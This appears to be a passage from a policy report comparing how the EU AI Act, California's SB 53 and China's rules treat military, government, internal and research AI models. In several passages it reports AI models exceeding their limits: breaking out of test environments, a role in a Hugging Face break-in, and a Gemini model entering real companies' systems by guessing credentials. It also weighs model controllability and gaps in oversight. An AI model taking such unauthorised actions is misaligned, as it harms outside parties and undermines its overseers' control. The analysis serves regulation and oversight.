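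Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but parts of the government kept working with the company. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, in April, NASA and the National Security Agency both began using it, according to news reports that Lin cited. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so the designation did not keep Anthropic's models out of every part of the department, at least at first.

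### Contract terms, AI laws and a European supplier

Both limits were company policy, which became binding when customers agreed to it. They applied only to Anthropic's models, and only while the Pentagon wanted those models. Once the Pentagon could get comparable models elsewhere, the limits no longer protected anyone from surveillance or autonomous weapons, though they still kept Anthropic from taking part.

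Frontier AI law had no visible role in the dispute. The government acted under procurement laws, and Anthropic relied on the Constitution and federal administrative law. California's SB 53 does not ban any uses, so Anthropic could not have told the Pentagon that the law required either limit.

Unlike a contract term, a law from Congress banning mass surveillance with AI would have applied whichever supplier the Pentagon chose, and "all lawful uses" would no longer have included such surveillance. A law might also have answered the Pentagon's objection, since elected legislators rather than a company would have set the limit. Part of Anthropic's complaint was that the law had not kept up with AI.

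Constantin argues that a European company refusing a military use would have "only its contract to stand on", because the AI Act excludes military systems and no regulator could intervene. This is right about the Act, because even if a model provider's duties under it still apply when it sells to a defence ministry, those duties give the provider no right to forbid a use that the ministry considers lawful.

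But the contrast with America is limited, because Anthropic had no AI regulator to turn to either, and a European company could also go to court under general law. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' freedom of expression, though governments can restrict it for national security if the restriction is proportionate. The EU's directive on defence procurement lets a ministry exclude a bidder it considers too unreliable to be safe, but lets bidders challenge such decisions. A government might try to avoid the directive by invoking its essential security interests, which the EU treaties protect.

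The company would be in a stronger position if the customer were a police force. The AI Act covers policing and bans some uses that a supplier might want to refuse, such as untargeted scraping of facial images to build a recognition database, even if the contract allows them.

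## Rules that apply to military AI in place of the civil ones

No AI law decided the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but other rules do apply to military AI, as defenders of the exemptions often point out. The EU's legislators argued that international law suits military AI better than the AI Act would, and Gambula cited the procurement and certification standards that defence suppliers have to meet. This argument is largely right for weapons but much weaker for general-purpose models, because most military rules concern whether a weapon hits its intended target, and few address whether a model could escape its operators or help someone build a biological weapon.

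### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It dates from 2012, and the latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops use them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these approvals for urgent military need. The directive bans no particular weapon, an official said at its release, according to Breaking Defense. Each weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on American defence legislation, explains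 that a person need not approve every shot. An officer can assess the surroundings, decide to launch the weapon and then leave it to operate alone.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) credited the directive with ensuring that these weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and can be stopped by their operators. Outsiders cannot easily check this. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

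The larger problem for frontier AI is the directive's scope. It applies to all parts of the Department of Defense, but not to the CIA. It also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The directive covers an armed drone that runs on a model from Tamarack, the imaginary company from earlier examples, but not the same model breaking into an enemy's network by itself. It probably also excludes a model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets to an officer, although CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

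President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Gallego feared that a rushed update would shorten testing or weaken human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

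### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, along with a framework for security agencies' use of AI. The framework banned some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for other uses that it classed as high-impact.

Neither document is in force any more. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for those systems, to issue a new governance policy within 90 days. They do not seem to have published one by early December.

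OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it, but it excludes national-security systems. Under federal law, that term covers classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or command of troops, but not routine office software, so the memorandum still applies to an unclassified army payroll system. The EU's exclusion is arguably wider here, because it depends on whether the purpose is military and makes no exception for office work.

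The new memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for its lawful use. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon and the intelligence director 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But a classified annex deals with sensitive matters, and nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum. The public text also defines "AI incident response" without assigning that job to anyone.

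Nguyen and Horowitz give fairly sympathetic assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former NSA official, notes that the Biden approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new one brings testing into the security agencies. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change but questions whether this White House will respect the limits it has written. EPIC is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

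The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model they rely on without government approval, a requirement that arose from the Anthropic dispute. This creates a safety risk. If a model behaved dangerously on a classified network, its developer, who probably understands it best, could not shut it down on its own. The agency would have to notice the problem and act on it.

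### What Congress has required

The closest American equivalent to a civil safety assessment is in the annual defence act for 2026, which is harder to rescind than a memorandum. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess its AI models, including their performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. The method is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems.

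A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used only for research, development or testing do not count. A model that 20 specialists use to plan cyberattacks would therefore escape the mandatory assessment, however capable it was. A threshold based on the number of users makes sense for office software, but it is a poor measure of how much damage a model could do. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the excluded systems may include some of the most powerful ones, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon plans to assess them.

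Another provision deals more directly with frontier AI. It creates a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. The committee must propose ways to assess and limit the risks of advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has no budget or staff of its own, and at the end of June there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up.

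By mid-October the House had passed a defence bill for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate draft would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law and add more specific requirements: operators would need a way to intervene, systems would have to keep records of how they chose targets, and AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House Armed Services Committee proposed its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department.

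These repositories would go further than SB 53 in one respect, since California does not require reports of near misses. But they would depend on testers and engineers for the information. Liang notes that the administration proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, even though the Senate draft would give that office more work.

### The 2026 executive order on frontier models

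The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, covers companies' models before release, whoever later buys them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the order provides for a government review before release and for classified benchmarks run by the NSA. Companies take part voluntarily. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order disclaims any power to require licences or permits for models.

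This is real testing for dangerous capabilities, which Directive 3000.09 does not provide, but it is almost impossible to assess from outside. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government completed its testing framework in August but had not released it a month later. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) found it unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies that join may still share models with other governments. It is also unclear whether a government-customised model needs its own test. That could matter a good deal because Claude Gov, for example, refuses less and has weaker monitoring than the public Claude.

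The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has the expertise, can keep secrets and is separate from the companies it tests. But it is part of the government that will use the models, and it uses frontier models itself, including Anthropic's Mythos, so it has an interest in getting capable models quickly.

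### European defence ministries and the European Defence Fund

Europe has no common equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Each ministry sets its own requirements in its contracts and tests whether the product meets them. Military aircraft need an airworthiness certificate, and networks that carry secrets need security accreditation. These controls are strict, but they depend on the type of equipment. A drone with a vision model has to be safe to fly, and a language model that drafts battle plans for a headquarters has to run on a secure network and meet the ministry's contract requirements. No European rule requires the ministry to check whether the model can deceive its users.

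The European Defence Fund does not fund lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over decisions to attack people, apart from some defensive systems. The Commission also screens proposals for ethical problems, with help from independent experts in the more serious cases. The Fund's written rules are therefore stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which bans nothing. But a government can build the same weapon with its own money, and the Fund's control ends with the project, as the Commission admitted to Besliu.

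Data-protection and human-rights law also constrain military and security uses of AI, especially surveillance. The EU's data-protection regulation does not cover national defence, though it usually covers the companies that collect the data, and many countries have their own rules for their armed forces. The European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exclusion for security agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. An agency that used AI to search intercepted messages would face the same requirements. These requirements protect people from the agency more strongly than a transparency report would, but they do little about a model that the agency itself cannot control.

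### The law of armed conflict and weapons reviews

The law of armed conflict applies to any weapon, with or without AI. Armed forces must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. A commander cannot escape these duties by leaving the decision to software. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires anyone who authorises or operates one to follow the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

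Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they study, develop or acquire. All EU members are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

Like a civil risk assessment, a weapons review happens before use and can stop a project, but the reviewers look for different things. They would ask whether a drone can tell a soldier from a farmer, and whether its errors would make attacks indiscriminate. They would have no particular reason to ask whether a thief could take the weights of the drone's language model, or whether the model would help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The reviewers usually work for the ministry whose weapon they review, states rarely publish the results, and few states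 are known to have a regular procedure.

General-purpose models also make it unclear what needs a review. A missile is plainly a weapon, but lawyers disagree about software that recommends targets, and a model that plans supply routes is hardly a weapon. If a military headquarters later uses the supply model to choose targets, there is no new purchase to prompt a review. A careful ministry would review the new use if it noticed the change.

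### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, might have provided common rules for public authorities' use of AI. The Council is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Governments that join the convention must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, provide remedies and set up independent oversight. The United States signed under Biden, but signing alone does not bind a country to carry it out.

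The convention has three exclusions, and they differ in strength.

| Subject | What the convention excludes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| National security | States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national-security interests | Those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions |
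| Defence | All matters relating to national defence | The law of armed conflict and other treaties, but nothing from the convention itself |
| Research | Work on systems not yet available for use | Tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law stay covered, as does a general duty to share information about risks |

The defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention is the broadest because the organisation's founding statute puts national defence outside its work. The convention covers ordinary policing, and a government could also apply it to its intelligence agencies because the national-security exclusion is optional.

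The convention's research exclusion is better designed than the EU's in one way, because it depends on whether testing could affect people's rights, not on whether it takes place in real-world conditions. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in might fall outside the exclusion if it put personal data at risk. But the convention binds states rather than companies, and each state chooses how to deal with private developers, so it would give a regulator no direct claim against OpenAI.

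### Four civil duties and their military counterparts

The AI Act and SB 53 both contain versions of the four duties below, although SB 53 requires only disclosure about outside evaluation. The closest military counterparts in December 2026 are these:

| Civil duty | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Assess catastrophic risk before use | Approval and testing of autonomous weapons; assessments of major AI systems due by January 2028 | Legal reviews of new weapons; each ministry's own tests |
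| Report incidents | No general AI scheme in public rules; Congress is considering one | No common AI scheme |
| Publish information | Some reports to Congress, with no general duty to publish them | Little, apart from basic facts about projects that the EU funds |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary NSA tests, outside the company but inside the government | Independent ethics experts for some EU-funded projects |

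The reports in the third row go to Congress. Since 2024 it has required the Pentagon to explain changes to Directive 3000.09, and it later added annual reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. These notices must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Congress therefore gets some information about autonomous weapons that no civil regulator gets about chatbots.

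Most of the rules with real force, including Directive 3000.09, the law of armed conflict, weapons reviews and the Fund's ban, govern the use of weapons. They address one kind of lost control, since a weapon that attacks the wrong people or ignores an order to stop would fail any serious review. They are poorly suited to a general-purpose model that copies itself to another server, misleads the staff who monitor it or attacks a civilian network during a test. The Trump memorandum's requirement of "controllability" could cover all of these cases, because it means being able to monitor and correct a system. But an agency would have to turn that requirement into tests, and if any has done so, the tests are not public.

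The defenders' argument is strongest on theft. Secret networks have had strict access rules for decades, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of security for a model's weights. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act adds a security framework for AI contractors, and the framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering. But the Pentagon has to weigh those protections against the risks of slowing AI down, and Hegseth put speed first in a January 2026 memo. Basumallik and colleagues quote its instruction to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. A secure military network also protects only the military's copy of the weights. A spy can still try to steal the original weights from the developer, which may protect them less well.

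### Independent oversight and secrecy

*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight now that governments see advanced AI as a strategic national asset and models have broken out of their test environments. Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the memorandum's accountability rules into law, so that the executive does not set its own limits.

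The obvious objection to testing military models is the need for secrecy. An evaluator learns what a model can do and how to make it fail, which would be useful to an enemy, and each additional evaluator might leak that information or be hacked. Publishing the tests could also let developers train models to pass them without making the models safer.

These are good reasons not to publish a full report on a model that plans cyberattacks, but weaker reasons to exclude outside inspectors, because governments already let independent bodies examine very secret work. In the United States, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has reviewed safety at nuclear-weapons plants since Congress created it in 1988. In the Netherlands, an independent committee inspects the intelligence services, reads their secret files and publishes what it can. The American board can only recommend changes, however,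 and all inspectors depend on the agency they inspect to show them what it has. A new AI inspectorate would also have to compete with AI companies for the few people who know how to test frontier models.

Much of the testing could happen before a model becomes secret. Most government-customised models start as commercial ones, so outside evaluators could test the commercial version for deception, willingness to help with weapons and attempts to escape, and publish the results with only the dangerous details removed. Inspectors with security clearances would then need to examine only what changed in the government version, such as its refusals and monitoring, so less of the evaluation would have to be secret.

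## Which developers and projects are exempt at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, the AI Act and SB 53 both apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No exemption covers any of these companies as a whole, but some of their projects fall outside one or both laws, as do some lesser-known developers.

The table below covers seven kinds of project. It assumes that each model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that its developer works in the place concerned and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, unless the row says otherwise. In the SB 53 column, "government" means the US federal government. "Disputed" means that the text supports both answers and neither a court nor a regulator has settled the question.

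| Project | AI Act | SB 53 | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commercial model that an army also uses | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Version of that model customised for the military or an intelligence agency | Disputed | Partly covered | Exempt |
| Model that a contractor trains only for defence | Disputed | Partly covered | Exempt |
| Government laboratory's own model, kept in-house | Probably exempt if military, otherwise disputed | Exempt if federal staff train it, disputed if a company runs the laboratory | Exempt |
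| Company's unreleased research model | Disputed | Covered | Exempt |
| University model | Exempt while used only for science, disputed once published | Covered | Exempt, disputed once published |
| Well-funded laboratory with no product or revenue | Disputed | Partly covered | Exempt |

China exempts the most developers and projects because its duties begin only when a service is offered to the public, while California exempts the fewest because its duties begin when a company starts training. Whether the EU's rules exempt a project is disputed in most cases, either because the military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, or because it is unclear whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

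Many projects don't need an exemption, because they are too small or in the wrong country for the rules to apply. Size is hard to check, since companies rarely publish their training compute. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters active at any one time by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. The estimates below use this rule unless another source is cited.

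### The largest commercial developers

xAI's Grok is a clear example of a public model that an army also uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That is fifty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and five times California's. Grok is also on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, but this does not change xAI's duties for the model it sells to everyone else.

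The other large American developers are in the same position. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, 26 times California's threshold for a large developer. All of them sell models in Europe, so the AI Office can question them even about projects that may be exempt. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office sent both companies formal requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about their models' break-ins were insufficient. Google has since had a similar incident. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope.

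California's more basic problem is knowing which companies its law covers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that SB 53 has no register of frontier developers, whereas New York's RAISE Act requires them to register. This hardly matters for OpenAI, but a little-known company could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without the state noticing. Legislators seem to have seen the problem, because *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered when it recommends new definitions.

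China's Interim Measures do not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic because neither company offers its models to the public in mainland China. If either did, the Measures would cover its models as a foreign service, and the central government could have the service blocked under Article 20 for breaking the rules.

DeepSeek is the closest Chinese equivalent. The Measures cover its public chatbot, but not the military vehicle using DeepSeek's AI that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the chatbot at the time, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 3 percent of California's. DeepSeek therefore had no duties under SB 53 for that model, regardless of any military use.

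### Versions for governments and defence contractors

Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for US agencies, is the best-documented government-customised model. SB 53 still applies to it, except for the duties that the two federal clauses remove. The EU's dispute over systems and models may never affect it, because there is no sign that Anthropic has supplied it in Europe.

The dispute matters more for a company like Mistral, the French developer. The AI Act covers Mistral's public models, and France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company in January 2026. It is not publicly known how much the ministry's versions differ from the public ones. Running them on the ministry's servers would not be enough to exempt them, because the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure as one way of placing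 it on the market. Mistral would have to rely on the military exclusion or on the clause protecting governments' national-security powers.

No contractor is publicly known to have trained a frontier-scale general-purpose model from scratch only for defence. The nearest cases differ in one of two ways:

- Scale AI's Defense Llama, announced in November 2024, is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3, so Scale did only a small part of the training.
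- Centaur, an AI pilot from the German company Helsing, has flown a Gripen fighter in tests, but it does one job and so is not a general-purpose model.

Most defence contractors probably fall outside the frontier rules because of the thresholds and definitions, so they don't need a military exclusion. Training a large language model is expensive, and a contractor can start from one that someone else has already paid to train.

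The clearest Chinese example is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned one of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama models on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban because it had published the weights. ChatBIT is exempt in China because nobody offered it to the public. It would also have been too small for SB 53, since training the original model took around 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the law's threshold.

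### State laboratories

No government is publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, has come closer than most with Falcon 180B, a 2023 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The institute published the weights, so it could not have called the model an internal government project anyway.

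In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to train scientific AI models on federal data using the national laboratories' supercomputers. The department has not published a compute figure that would show whether any of these models approaches the frontier. If one does, California probably could not regulate the department's own work, though it might have a claim against a private company that ran the laboratory.

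Government laboratories also use commercial models. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear-weapons laboratory. OpenAI is still the model's developer, so SB 53 still applies to the company.

State ownership doesn't exempt a developer in China. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the first developers to win approval for public chatbots, in August 2023. A laboratory run by the army or a ministry would be exempt if it didn't serve the public, however large its models were. If such a laboratory exists, the Interim Measures would produce no record of it.

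### Models that stay inside a company

The most important real case of an unreleased model is OpenAI's "internal-only research model", which Andrš discusses and which had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 applies to it if its training used more than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI has not published how many it used.

Meta has published more about a different model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it announced in April 2025. Meta said that Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and that the Llama 4 training data totaled more than 30 trillion tokens. That suggests about 5.2 × 10^25 operations if Behemoth was trained on all of it. Meta used Behemoth as a "teacher" for a smaller model, Llama 4 Maverick. It released Maverick but does not seem to have released Behemoth.

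Behemoth would therefore be over the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only about halfway to California's threshold. One of the Commission's tests for internal use is whether a model is essential to a product, and a model whose answers train a commercial product arguably is. Meta could reply that Behemoth was a development tool and never reached the market. Nobody has had to decide, because Meta did this work before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. California's SB 53 would not cover Behemoth, whether or not it counted as research, because the model is below the state's threshold.

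California's law clearly covers a larger unreleased model, but its practical effect depends on the developer. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define "extensively". The state receives only summaries of the developer's risk assessments, without the underlying test results, and cannot independently check them. Kwon and Casper add that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs. A safety report on the public model could be a poor guide to the risks of such a version.

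### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best real example of a well-funded laboratory without a product. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion even though it had no revenue.

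SSI has not disclosed how much computing it has used, but it could afford to cross California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training runs might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, less than 5 percent of what SSI had raised. This estimate excludes salaries, failed runs and smaller experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

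If SSI has crossed the threshold, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, since that depends on revenue, not investment. It would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. It would not have to write a safety framework or send summaries of risk from internal use to the state. Those two duties matter most for a company that keeps all its models internal. The attorney general also could not fine it under SB 53.

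The EU has even less basis for regulating SSI. The company's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and because it sells nothing, it is hard to argue that an internal model is essential to a product. The table lists this kind of laboratory as disputed in the EU because one with European staff might be covered, but SSI itself probably isn't, given where it is located.

A revenue test is a reasonable way to decide who must do paperwork, since start-ups can least afford it, but it makes much less sense as a measure of danger. A company with little revenue that has raised $3 billion can still pay someone to write a safety framework. Legislators could fix this by also counting money raised or spent on computing.

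### Apertus, a university model

Apertus is a large language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 under an open licence. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

At that size, Apertus exceeds the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model but falls below the one for systemic risk. It is at about 6 percent of California's threshold. Its developers published the training summary that the AI Act requires, so they do not seem to have relied on the research exclusions. Their open licence exempts them from some of the other documentation requirements.

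In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission explains that it raised the threshold for a general-purpose model from the one in an earlier draft. It did so partly because some of the smaller models on its list were research projects by academic groups and non-profits, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That reasoning might have supported an exemption for universities, but the Commission did not write one. A university that trains a larger model and publishes it still has to consider whether publication was a commercial activity.

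Compute thresholds matter more than research exemptions for universities too, because SB 53 would not apply to a university until it trained a model with sixteen times the compute used for Apertus.

### 2 × 10^26 operations and a defence ministry

An imaginary company, Tamarack, illustrates how the exemptions and thresholds interact. It has $2 billion in yearly revenue, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it publicly. A version for a defence ministry then needs another 10^24 operations of fine-tuning, which either Tamarack or an independent contractor could do. At the prices above, the original training costs about $280 million and the fine-tuning about $1.4 million.

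| Test | Threshold | Figure in this case | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | 2.01 × 10^26 if Tamarack fine-tunes | Yes, twenty times over |
| EU, contractor that knows the original compute | 6.7 × 10^25 operations | 10^24 | No |
| EU, contractor that cannot know or estimate it | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 | No |
| California, frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | 2.01 × 10^26 if Tamarack fine-tunes | Yes |
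| California, contractor's own training | More than 10^26 operations | 10^24 | No |
| California, large developer | More than $500 million in revenue | $2 billion | Yes |
| China | None | Does not matter | Does not apply |

If Tamarack does the fine-tuning, the model's total compute rises by half a percent. The Commission asks providers to report compute to two significant figures, so Tamarack would report 2.0 × 10^26 in its notification both before and after. The ministry's version counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the national-security clause is Tamarack's best chance of keeping that version outside the AI Office's oversight.

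If the contractor does the work, it has no duties as a model provider. However, if it cannot find out or estimate how much computing went into the original model, the guidelines require it to use a stricter limit, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. A contractor that used 5 × 10^24 operations would become a provider with systemic-risk duties if Tamarack kept the original figure secret, but not if Tamarack disclosed it. The contractor therefore has reason to ask for the figure before it starts.

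The contractor also has to be independent of the original provider. Under the guidelines, further training "on behalf of" the original provider counts as the provider's own work, and control over the weights may indicate who is really modifying the model. If Tamarack kept the weights on its own servers and the ministry fine-tuned the model through an interface, Tamarack might still count as the one modifying it.

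If Tamarack is based in California, its duties depend on which country's defence ministry is buying. The two federal clauses reduce those duties if the customer is the Pentagon, but not if it is Germany's defence ministry, because both clauses mention only the US federal government. For the German sale, Tamarack's framework must cover the German version, and its assessments must include catastrophic risks from the German army's use of it.

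German secrecy rules are not among SB 53's grounds for redaction either. Tamarack could probably rely on one of the permitted grounds, since a document that exposes an ally's military plans might also harm US national security. But if the EU's courts decide that the military exclusion covers models, Tamarack might have to disclose more about a German military model to California than to the EU, which California's legislators probably did not intend.

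In some cases, only the defence version of a model exceeds the compute threshold. If Tamarack had used 9.95 × 10^25 operations to train its public model, that model would be just under California's threshold. Another 10^24 operations would bring the ministry's version to 1.005 × 10^26, and Tamarack would become a frontier developer because of its defence work alone.

China's rules need no arithmetic, since an army's version would be exempt whether the fine-tuning took 10^24 operations or a hundred times as many.

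### Moving work into an exempt category

A developer that wanted to escape these rules would have several ways to try. Most cost far more than compliance.

Becoming a purely military supplier would be the worst way to gain an exemption. OpenAI's main Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, about 1.5 percent of its 2025 revenue. For Tamarack, the EU's maximum fine would be about $60 million, and failing to send California four quarterly summaries would cost at most $4 million. No company would give up nearly all of its customers to avoid penalties of that size. The AI Office's power to take a model off the market is a bigger threat, but leaving the civilian market to avoid it would have the same effect.

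A company that keeps a model in-house gives up the sales it would have made, and gains no exemption in California and only a disputed one in the EU. Companies have other reasons to do it, though. Kwon and Casper argue that automating scarce expertise, such as AI research, gives a competitive advantage too valuable to give up, and that companies may prefer to keep some uses away from outsiders. An exemption could make this choice slightly more attractive without being the reason for it, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it was the reason.

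SB 53 counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or share an owner. If a company moved its research into a new firm with no revenue to keep that firm from being a large developer in California, it would therefore have to give up control of the laboratory doing its most valuable work. An independent start-up can avoid that status more easily, partly because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. An independent laboratory that made its first sales in January 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028, even if it earned billions in its first year.

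The least burdensome option is for the government customer to hire another company to adapt the model. In the EU, that contractor could spend about $90 million on computing to modify Tamarack's model before becoming a provider. The main drawback for Tamarack is that it would probably have to hand over its weights, which are its most valuable asset and a target for thieves. A company that already installs its models on a ministry's servers has accepted most of that risk.

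The last option is to give up the EU market of about 450 million people. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU can avoid being the provider if it excludes use of its model in the EU in a "clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If another firm still builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that firm becomes the provider.

Meta has done something similar. Its licences for the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that process images grant no rights to people or companies based in the EU. In 2024, Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for such decisions, and its main dispute at the time was over the use of personal data for training. The licences probably do not meet the Commission's standard, because Europeans can still use products that other companies build on the models. They are still the closest thing to public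 evidence that a frontier developer has changed how it offers a model because of European rules, but they concern territory, not the military or research exemptions.

There is no well-known case of a developer restructuring its work to gain one of those exemptions. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026 and the EU's fines have been available only since August, so companies have had little time or reason to try. The lack of a known case is also weak evidence that none has done so, because companies don't have to announce that they consider a project exempt. The first signs might appear in tenders, if defence ministries began to buy a model's weights from one company and the fine-tuning from another. But a ministry could also split the contract for ordinary reasons, such as keeping its secret data from the company that built the model.
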